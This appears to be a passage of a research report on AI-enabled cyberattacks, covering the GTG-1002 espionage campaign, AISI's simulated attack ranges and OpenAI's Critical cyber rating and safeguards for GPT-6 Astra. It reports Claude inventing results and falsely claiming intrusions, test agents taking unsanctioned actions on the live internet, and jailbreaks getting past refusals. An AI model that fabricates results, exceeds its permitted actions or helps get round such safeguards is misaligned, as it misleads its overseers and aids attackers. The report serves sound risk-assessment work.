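Graham gave Congress a preliminary estimate that Claude, under one human operator, had done the work of a ten-person team. This is close to restating the claim that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, so it adds little separate evidence. An operator who does only a tenth of the work can get through as much as ten people, but one who does a fifth can get through only as much as five, so the estimate fits only the top of that range.

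The blog post gives a more concrete measure, which is that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Anthropic seems to use "campaign" here for the attack on a single organisation. Thirty full-length attacks would then have needed 120 to 180 critical decisions, and the real number was probably much lower because most attacks failed. One or two people could manage that over a few weeks. But this count covers only the critical decisions, and CyberScoop reported that people also had to check the model's output throughout.

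Anthropic's blog post originally stated that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. A day later the company corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The corrected rate is still too fast for someone to have been typing the requests one by one. Anthropic also treats it as proof that the model was working autonomously, but that claim is too strong, because ordinary software can send requests quickly without deciding anything. The content of the work, such as choosing which stolen login to try where, is better evidence of autonomy, but outsiders have not been able to examine it.

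The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) describes the operation as "AI-assisted, partially autonomous", and the evidence supports that description. Klein similarly told CyberScoop that Anthropic had not called the attack fully automatic because it still needed a human operator.

### Invented results

Claude often overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. It reported logins that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Klein told the Journal that Claude also claimed to have got into internal systems when it had not. Anthropic concludes that the operators had to check every result carefully, which slowed them down, and that such errors remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic gives no error rate, so readers cannot tell how much of the time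 saved was lost to checking.

Some of these errors would barely slow an attacker. If a login doesn't work, the agent finds out the first time it tries it and can move on. A false report that a document is secret and valuable is harder to catch, because the agent can't test it on the victim's network and someone who knows the subject has to read the document. This is a serious problem for spies, who need accurate information. It matters less to criminals who plan to lock every file or threaten to publish them all, so these errors might hold back an extortion gang less than they held back GTG-1002.

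The operators may have wanted human approvals even if the model had been reliable, because a government that breaks into another government's systems has good reason to have a person authorise each step. Graham testified that the attack fundamentally needed people at these points, but Anthropic does not separate the approvals that the model's mistakes made necessary from those the operators would have wanted anyway. The case therefore shows how much autonomy this group allowed the model, which may be less than the model could have handled.

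### The dispute over the report

Many security researchers were unimpressed, and their most practical complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that other organisations can use to check for the same intruder. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing products could detect the tools it described. The Stack quoted a consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

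Klein replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. That is a reasonable answer for a large company with such an agreement, but a school or clinic without one could not use the indicators to check its own systems, although this group had shown no interest in such places. Anthropic has since changed its practice. Its September 2026 report included indicators, though it still gave no overall figures for the scale of misuse (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*).

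Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but asked which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done just as well. Anthropic has not fully answered this question about uplift. It acknowledges in its report that the group relied overwhelmingly on standard security tools, and Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. AI helped by letting a few people run many familiar steps against many targets. Beaumont is right that nothing in the campaign was technically new, but that does not contradict Anthropic's main claim, which is about labour.

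Ars Technica questioned the value of the automation when so few attacks succeeded, and asked whether traditional, human-run attacks would have done better. A commentary in SC Media put the success rate at roughly 10 to 17%, and noted that this could reflect good defences or the limits of the AI. There is no comparable figure for a human team against the same 30 organisations, so the rate doesn't show whether AI helped or hurt. Anthropic also cut the campaign short, so some of the failures may have been unfinished attacks. Four intrusions may be an excellent result for the attacker if the same few people could otherwise have attacked only two or three targets.

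Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the case. It sells Claude to defenders, and it ends its report by urging security teams to adopt AI. Graham also used the case to argue for tight controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But announcing that spies had used its product to break into governments reflects poorly on a company that promotes itself as careful. Anthropic's interest is a good reason to doubt its emphasis on autonomy and "firsts", but a weaker reason to doubt that the campaign took place.

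Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build something private, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Graham said they chose Claude because American models were the best available. His explanation is simpler and fits better with the group's efforts to hide.

### How much rests on Anthropic's word

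Almost all the public information about the campaign comes from Anthropic, including the number of targets and successes, the division of labour between the AI and its human operators, the AI's errors, and the attribution. Later official documents don't independently confirm this account. The House Committee on Homeland Security relied on Anthropic's own report in its letter to the company, and Graham testified under oath but as Anthropic's witness. When the SC Media commentary appeared, no government intelligence agency had publicly backed the attribution.

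Some of these claims deserve more trust than others. Anthropic has records of what the operators asked Claude to do and how it responded, so it is well placed to describe the model's tasks and mistakes. It is less able to know what happened inside a victim's network, especially since the model's reports of success were sometimes false. Anthropic says it validated the handful of intrusions it counts, but does not explain how. The attribution and the percentage depend most on evidence or methods that outsiders cannot check.

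Independent evidence from a different Chinese campaign now gives some support to the general pattern Anthropic described. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held stolen source code and the operators' own logs. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the operators used Claude Code together with the Chinese model DeepSeek. They stole employee data from a Thai government system, breached an Afghan government system for citizens' complaints, and attacked financial firms. This evidence does not confirm Anthropic's 80 to 90% figure, because the uses SC Media lists, such as reworking attack code and producing phishing pages, are compatible with much closer human direction.

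### A state group's success and weaker attackers

If Anthropic's account is broadly right, the campaign clearly met the first of the five conditions for a practical attack, because the model did the task against real organisations, with people approving the main steps. The campaign did not meet the second condition, reliability, because most attacks failed and people had to check the results.

The third condition, cost, is harder to judge because Anthropic published no prices, but the timed examples allow a rough estimate of the human labor. At the upper end, the two reviews take 30 minutes per attack. With four successes in 30 attempts, each success would take an average of 7.5 attempts, or just under four hours of review. The true figure could be lower, because failed attacks rarely get as far as theft, or higher, because the examples leave out the checking in other phases. The estimate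 also excludes the model's fees and the cost of the scaffold, which a state can easily afford but a small gang might not.

The group met the fourth condition, access to a model without effective safeguards, for only a few weeks. It met the fifth, success against the target's real defences, in only a handful of cases. Those few successes matter a great deal because large technology companies and government agencies usually have security staff.

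Anthropic claimed in November 2025 that less experienced and less well-resourced groups could "now potentially" carry out attacks like this, but the case itself did not show that. Graham's testimony a month later made the narrower claim that the attack demonstrated models could help dedicated, sophisticated groups. GTG-1002 had people who could build the scaffold and recognise a false result. A beginner would have lacked both skills, and a tool that greatly increases an expert's output would not necessarily supply them.

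But a scaffold is software, so others can copy it once somebody has built it. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that the same methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, and that publicly available software reproduced much of the scaffolding. The obstacle that Klein had called the hardest part lasted less than a year, and such operations no longer require a state's resources, however common they may be.

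Unlike a spy who needs one particular ministry's files, weaker attackers can also choose victims with poor defences. Michael Coates, a former head of security at Mozilla who testified alongside Graham, expected small businesses to face the kind of full-scale attack once reserved for critical infrastructure. He pointed out that hospitals, schools and small firms often rely on slow or manual processes to detect and respond to intruders. A model that failed against most of GTG-1002's targets could do considerably better against such organisations.

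## The UK government's simulated networks, from The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The International AI Safety Report concluded in early 2026 that AI models could not reliably carry out a long cyberattack without people. That was fair at the time, because although models could solve difficult hacking puzzles, none had completed the UK government's simulated attack on a small company network. One did so in April. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network in every run they finished.

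The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs these tests, in some cases before a developer releases the model. Because AISI builds the networks itself, it can repeat an attack and count the failures as well as the successes. This lets it measure reliability, time and cost, which Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 left largely unknown. The tests are less realistic than an actual attack, however, because nobody was defending the networks and no organisation depended on them.

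### Two ranges with few defences

AISI has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023, first by asking chatbots questions and then with capture-the-flag puzzles. By 2026 even the hard puzzles were becoming too easy. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Each puzzle also tests one skill in isolation, whereas an intruder has to combine dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that require long chains of actions.

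The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company network. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment in a factory or power station. It has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but models took longer to master it. The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty because the designers chose what to count as a step.

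On both ranges, the model starts with initial access, and the designers built in a vulnerable route for it to find. The ranges therefore mostly test work inside a network, including lateral movement, which few of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study had used Claude for. Neither range has staff looking for intruders or much defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. For these reasons, AISI would not say whether a model that completed a range could attack a well-defended company.

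The lack of defenders in the simulated networks matters less when judging the danger to a small organisation, because an unmonitored network is a reasonable model of a firm like DPP.

### The first completed attacks

AISI has published two sets of results for Mythos Preview, and people often confuse them because both appear under the same name. The results come from different checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during development.

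The earlier checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps per attempt. The three successes account for 96 of the 220 total steps, so the seven failures averaged just under 18 steps, more than halfway through. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. The earlier checkpoint could not complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the part of the range that resembles an ordinary office network, so this result is little evidence of how well the model could attack industrial equipment.

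AISI then received a newer Mythos checkpoint, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier Mythos checkpoint.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was twice as good. A model with a 45% success rate would have about a one-in-four chance of succeeding three or fewer times in ten, and about the same chance of succeeding six or more times, so luck could explain much of the difference on The Last Ones. The result on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, is better evidence of a real improvement.

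Because errors compound over a long chain, small gains in accuracy can also produce large gains in completed attacks. A model that never recovered from a mistake would need to get 96.3% of steps right to finish a 32-step attack in 3 attempts out of 10 (0.963^32 ≈ 0.30), and 98.4% to finish it in 6 out of 10. Real agents do recover, so these figures are not estimates of Mythos Preview's accuracy. But they help explain how a model could go from failing most attacks to completing most of them without getting dramatically better at any single step.

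The difference between checkpoints also complicates capability thresholds. Developers usually have to test a model before they finish improving it, and AISI warned that results can change with later versions of the same model. A test of an early checkpoint may therefore understate the capabilities of the version customers eventually get.

### How results grow with the computing budget

A model's score also depends on how long the testers let it work. AISI limits the number of tokens, or fragments of words, that a model can read and write in each attempt. This also limits spending, because every token takes computing power. On the two ranges, the limit was 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

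AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every attempt at 10 million, it would have recorded no completed attacks, and the early-2026 verdict would have seemed to hold for longer than it did.

In an earlier study with Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, AISI gave older and newer models much larger token budgets than testers normally allow. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

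AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add about 5.4 points. More tokens would keep helping, but each gain of 5.4 points would take twice as many additional tokens as the one before, with the next taking another 50 million and the one after that another 100 million.

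Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones. Many older models levelled off early because they lost track of their work or could not recover from a failure, faults that the International AI Safety Report also described. Testers therefore lost little by stopping them early. AISI dates the change to about November 2025, after which a test with a modest budget could miss much of a model's ability.

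This kind of persistence seems to suit hacking. AISI found that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, and an intruder can usually tell quickly whether a login or an exploit has worked. On a set of health questions, by contrast, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget.

The computing a task needs also rises with the time it would take a skilled person. In cyber and software work, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these most resemble a real intrusion. A developer that tests with a low limit could conclude that its model is far from a threshold that an attacker willing to spend more could already reach.

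These tests cost little. AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive when the limit was 50 million tokens. An attempt at a range with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. For that amount, Opus 4.6 completed only half of The Last Ones on average.

Irregular has proposed cost per success as a fairer measure because it includes failed attempts. AISI found that as the budget grows, cost per success first falls, because more attempts succeed, and later rises, because attempts that have already gone wrong keep using tokens. The cost of one attempt can therefore be misleading in either direction, depending on the tester's budget limit.

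### The cyber time horizon

AISI tracks progress from one model to the next using the cyber time horizon, which is the length of task, in expert human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 80%. AISI takes self-contained tasks that require a model to find and exploit weaknesses, and assigns each the time an expert would need. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on all the tasks, fits a curve to show how success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve reaches 80%.

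With a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5's result was 16 minutes. This is the time an expert would need to do the work, and the model might have been faster or slower.

If the best models' horizon doubles every *d* months, a horizon of *H* minutes becomes *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Starting from 16 minutes, the horizon would reach about 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster rate. After two years it would be roughly two hours or nine hours. A council planning its IT spending two years ahead would therefore be preparing for very different attackers under the two estimates.

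The 4.7-month figure looks fairly robust for the models it covers. Leaving out any single model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by more than the tasks could measure. The set had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the small budget. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the budget limit. The results therefore give only a lower bound on each model's ability. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

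A later estimate in AISI's account of test-time computing put the time horizon of the best models at roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. The measured rate of progress, like the measured horizon, therefore depends partly on how many tokens testers allow.

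Neither the 2-hour nor the 14-hour estimate is reliable as an exact figure. The 14-hour estimate exceeds the 12-hour maximum that AISI had given for its tasks, so it depends on extrapolating the fitted curve. The 2-hour estimate looks low for models that had completed every task of eight hours or more, probably because the fit uses the whole task set and models still fail some tasks that people find quick. Even so, the 4.7-month trend would not have passed 94 minutes until September 2026, a year after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, and AISI estimated that the best models had passed that level well before then.

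### Zero Energy

The ranges were also becoming too easy. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 both nearly completed The Last Ones. AISI had been building harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC, and on 1 December it published results from the hardest one in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

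The biggest change from the earlier ranges is that AISI planted no route through Zero Energy's network. The designers of The Last Ones knew it could be solved because they had built in a solution. For Zero Energy, AISI followed standard defensive practice and tried to leave no way in. The technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), gives the purpose as testing whether models can discover and exploit a path through such a network by themselves. The models received only an objective.

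| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated fault in the testing infrastructure, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, shortly before OpenAI released it.

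Much of the news coverage led with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run is a better guide to what an attacker could expect, and it took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Some coverage also contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares building a test with passing it. A fair comparison would be with the time a team of human experts takes to attack the same network.

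The model succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on this range is very probably above three-quarters, though not necessarily 100%. A model with a true rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of a perfect record over 12 runs. Mythos Preview had success rates of 30% and 60% on a much easier range in the spring.

Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. The agents described in the International AI Safety Report forgot what they had already done and failed to recover from simple errors. An agent with those faults could hardly have investigated productively for 15 hours.

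Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer. AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and sees no sign that progress is slowing.

### From no successes to a perfect record

GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy every time, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This probably exaggerates the difference between them, because a model that completes nine-tenths of an attack counts as a failure, just like one that gets nowhere. Thesis9 also reports that AISI cautioned that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

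Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models on a wider range of tests. In one set, a model must find unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels may not match how difficult the challenges are for a model. On a separate set of longer attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59% with GPT-6 Astra, a large gain for one generation of models. But GPT-6 Astra still solved nothing at the highest level, so its perfect record on Zero Energy does not mean that it can break into every system.

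### How far the result applies to real networks

AISI switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public models. The results therefore measure what the models can do, but not how much of that an ordinary customer could get them to do. They are most relevant to anyone who obtains such a model without its safeguards, such as by stealing its weights or waiting for an open-weight model to reach the same level.

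The network had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems were watching for an intruder and responding, so the test doesn't show whether the models could have worked for 15 hours without being caught. There are reasons to doubt that they could. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a June study from Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab using its own ranges, found that agents left warning signs when defences were present and that their results varied a lot from run to run. The study predates the Astra models, but Google's researchers later found the same lack of stealth in automated tools that criminals were using against real targets.

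If GPT-6.2 Astra's median run began at 6pm, it would finish at 9.24 the next morning. A round-the-clock security team could do a great deal in those 15 hours, but a small office might be closed for nearly all of them. If GPT-6 Astra's median run began at 6pm on a Friday, it would finish shortly after half past twelve on Sunday.

A mistake in setting up the test also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no logins, but AISI regards the result as a test of assumed compromise, in which the attacker can already reach internal systems at the start. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also began after initial access, so none of the three ranges has shown a complete intrusion from outside.

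How much this matters depends on how hard it is for the attacker to get initial access. Criminals can often buy it, so many of their attacks begin roughly where the models did, but a spy with one particular target may not be able to buy access to it.

The mistake also made Zero Energy less secure than its designers intended, which weakens its description as a hardened network. Real networks also have many unintended openings, such as the old administrator account at DPP, so the mistake makes the test harder to interpret but not much less realistic. AISI plans to split the next version into two tests, one starting outside the network and the other starting from a foothold.

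Zero Energy is also smaller than most corporate networks. Thesis9 observes that a small network gives an intruder fewer ways in but also less to search. The range has no real users and, unlike most modern offices, no cloud services. It also has no neglected old systems, which probably made the task harder than attacking a typical small firm. Zorz adds that AISI had to turn off some built-in protections that did not work well in a simulation, and that the systems lacked recent security updates. The models had a single narrow goal, which did not include stealing or damaging anything.

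AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". A better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve on it. The models also worked without internet access, which a real attacker would have. AISI has good reason to be careful about allowing access. In July 2026, agents in 10 of 122 runs of another test took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, although AISI's *Incident Report* describes no resulting harm.

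The result is a "floor" for the models' ability, since they can do at least this much. It doesn't set a minimum for their chances against a live company, because the lack of defenders and the head start made the task easier. A model that solves Zero Energy every time could still fail against a bank whose staff spot it in the first hour. AISI also did not measure uplift, but it considers the result strong enough to support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

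### What a completed attack costs

If a model succeeds every time, its cost per success equals its average cost per attempt. AISI's median of $168 is a reasonable guide to that average, although a few very long runs could pull the average higher. If the true success rate were only 78%, the same cost per attempt would mean about $215 per success. Both figures are less than half the $500 per success in the earlier hypothetical example of a cheap but unreliable attack.

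The price covers only the use of the model. An attacker must also obtain initial access and a working scaffold, choose a victim, and find a way to profit from the attack. But using the model, the part AISI measured, is quickly getting cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost 61% less than GPT-6 Astra's and took 64% less time. It got through a much better defended network than The Last Ones with 73.1 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million AISI had allowed for each attempt at The Last Ones.

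An attack on a poorly protected school or charity may not need a model as capable as either of these. The Last Ones resembles such a network more closely than Zero Energy does, and AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had access. Limits on the models' ability and reliability, and the cost of running them, no longer offer much protection to an organisation with old software and nobody reading its alerts. Its safety depends much more on whether attackers can get such a model without effective safeguards.

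## OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6 Astra as Critical

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level no previous OpenAI model had reached. It released the model to the public two days later, three months before AISI published its Zero Energy results. The rating did not stop the release, but OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for a Critical model, both during development and before customers can use it. How much that helps a school or a small firm depends on what the threshold was meant to detect and how well the safeguards work.

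### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI's thresholds come from its Preparedness Framework, the rules it first published in December 2023 for models that could cause severe harm. The framework has two levels for cyber capability, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks someone can run. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real attacks.

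A model is Critical if it meets either of two harder conditions, which OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out:

1. It can find zero-days of every severity and write working exploits for them, in many critical systems that are hardened and in real use, with no human intervention.
2. Given only a general goal, it can devise a new attack strategy and carry it out from end to end against hardened targets.

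A hardened system is one that its owners have made difficult to attack by installing updates, removing unneeded accounts and software, and adding layers of defense that contain an intruder who gets through the first one. DPP's network was not hardened, because it still had a forgotten administrator account.

The first condition specifies zero-days because they work even against a fully updated system. Requiring all levels of severity excludes a model that finds only minor flaws. Ruling out human intervention excludes a model that needs an expert to point it to the promising part of a program or redirect it when an approach fails. GTG-1002's use of Claude would not have demonstrated this ability, because people approved the main steps.

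Only the second condition requires an end-to-end attack. A model can meet the first by writing exploits in a laboratory, without entering an organisation's network. The Critical rating therefore covers two different abilities, and defenders cannot tell from the rating alone which of them a model has. The definition also does not specify how many systems count as "many" or which ones count as "critical systems".

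### Ability, cost and expected harm

Other developers set different thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' thresholds as they stood in January 2026. That same month, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, compared a wider group of developers that included Magic, which builds AI for programming.

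| Developer | When a model crosses the threshold | What the threshold measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Critical) | It can exploit zero-days in many hardened systems, or run a new kind of attack on hardened targets, without human help | Ability |
| Anthropic | It can significantly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by running large intrusions that are hard to detect | Ability, including help given to people |
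| Google DeepMind | It helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Expected harm |
| Magic | It cuts an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold, for example in finding new zero-days | Cost |

These definitions can classify the same model differently. OpenAI's does not depend on expected harm, which is the likelihood of each possible attack multiplied by the damage it would do, added up over all attacks. A model that could break into a fully updated web browser would be Critical under OpenAI's definition even if only 50 vetted laboratories could use it and it never harmed anyone. A model that could break into only neglected networks would not be Critical, even if it were open to everyone and criminals used it to rob an extra 10,000 small organisations a year at an average loss of £20,000, causing £200 million of damage a year. This second model might cross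 Google DeepMind's threshold, depending on what the company counts as severe.

A third approach is to base the threshold on cost. If an expert team spends $1 million to find a zero-day, a model crosses Magic's threshold once it lets the same team do so for $100,000, even if people still guide every step. Under a similar measure in OpenAI's 2023 draft, a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key tasks. OpenAI later dropped the measure, and Jackson and colleagues could not say why.

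The thresholds also have much in common. The Frontier Model Forum found that its members have rules about helping beginners and about attacks that run without people, and that nearly all of them also treat the discovery of zero-days as a major marker. They generally set no threshold for how much skilled, well-funded groups might gain from a model, and they have not agreed on what counts as a well-protected target.

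The Forum leaves open whether a developer should count the combined effect of helping thousands of beginners a little, or only the help that lets one attacker do something enormous. This matters a great deal to small organisations, because a threshold that counts only the enormous attack will miss most of the harm they are likely to suffer.

### From "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could no longer rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It acted before it had finished testing, which left it a margin.

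OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new, stricter security rules, which called for isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and better protection of the model's weights. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. Some of these steps guard against theft, and others against the model doing something nobody asked for. OpenAI had recent reason to worry about the second risk, because an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had exposed weaknesses in how OpenAI ran training and tests, although Astra was not involved.

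On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced the provisional judgement with a firm one that Astra met the threshold. The same day, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that a broad release was coming soon, but that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full capabilities. The release came on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

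### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, explains the rating in terms close to the first condition. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The detailed evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical safety report released with the model.

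Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. That score is less impressive than it looks, because the model may have learned about the flaws in training, and in one case it succeeded by recalling a different published flaw from the one it had been given. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test. In another internal test, with 22 targets modelled on the kinds of software OpenAI uses, Astra broke 10 and Sol broke one.

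Two longer trials most closely match the wording of the threshold. In these trials, OpenAI's experts set Astra to work on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They gave it the source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but could not offer it ideas or steer its research.

Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra needed up to 12 hours to turn limited access to a machine running the operating system into much greater control.

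Those results fit most of the first condition because they involved unknown flaws, hardened products and no expert guidance. Whether they cover "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement. The operating-system attack also assumed that the attacker was already on the machine, so it covers a middle stage of an intrusion, not the initial break-in.

Irregular's separate tests of Astra support the claim of a large jump more clearly than the claim about hardened targets. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) involving real, off-the-shelf software and hardware, compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The largest gain was on the easy challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

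OpenAI did report such a success, but its test differed from Irregular's. Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protective layers, so the browser attack that succeeded in its test would not have worked by itself against an ordinary installation. The attack in OpenAI's test got past that layer in the public version of the browser. OpenAI also ran its trials at a very high effort setting, with dozens of helper agents and more than a day to work, and AISI's experience with token budgets suggests that this could matter a lot. Most likely, Astra could defeat some hardened products if someone spent enough on the attempt, and failed against others.

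Irregular also found that Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at avoiding detection, with success rates of 52% and 51%. The cost per success fell to roughly a third, assuming the same price per token. Attackers with a model like this could therefore afford more attempts, though each would be about as easy to detect.

In September, OpenAI had much less evidence for the second condition, which concerns whole attacks. Irregular's long scenarios came closest to testing it, and Astra completed 9 of the 10 at least once. AISI added the Zero Energy results in December, but the models in that test started with access to internal systems.

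### What the safeguards do

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, then tested it with jailbreaks, prompts that other AI models had written to get past earlier versions' refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because these prompts were deliberately hard, the remaining 8.5% is a poor guide to how Astra responds to ordinary users. But a determined attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, so this calculation only illustrates why refusals cannot be the whole defence.

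OpenAI adds several other safeguards. Fast classifiers pick out conversations about cybersecurity and pass them to a slower, more thorough model, which blocks high-risk answers. In higher-risk uses, another system monitors Astra's internal patterns as it works and pauses the output if they suggest that something harmful is coming. OpenAI can also restrict or ban suspicious accounts, or give them a more cautious version of the model.

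Four private companies attacked the combined system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own testers, who had the advantage of seeing the safeguard rules and the model's private reasoning, found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. OpenAI accepts that some widely reusable jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

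OpenAI also limits access to Astra's cyber capabilities. Ordinary customers may not use Astra to search for flaws on a large scale or to chain exploits together, but vetted defenders can apply for a more permissive configuration called Daybreak Blue. Under the ordinary rules, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for test exploits, which defenders use to confirm flaws, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue.

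Both figures come from the same model, so the protection depends on keeping the wrong people out of trusted accounts. OpenAI lists hijacked accounts among the threats it plans for and requires individual members to turn on extra account security. In November it added a more specialised product, which *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes as a version of Astra designed to keep research on security flaws within its agreed scope.

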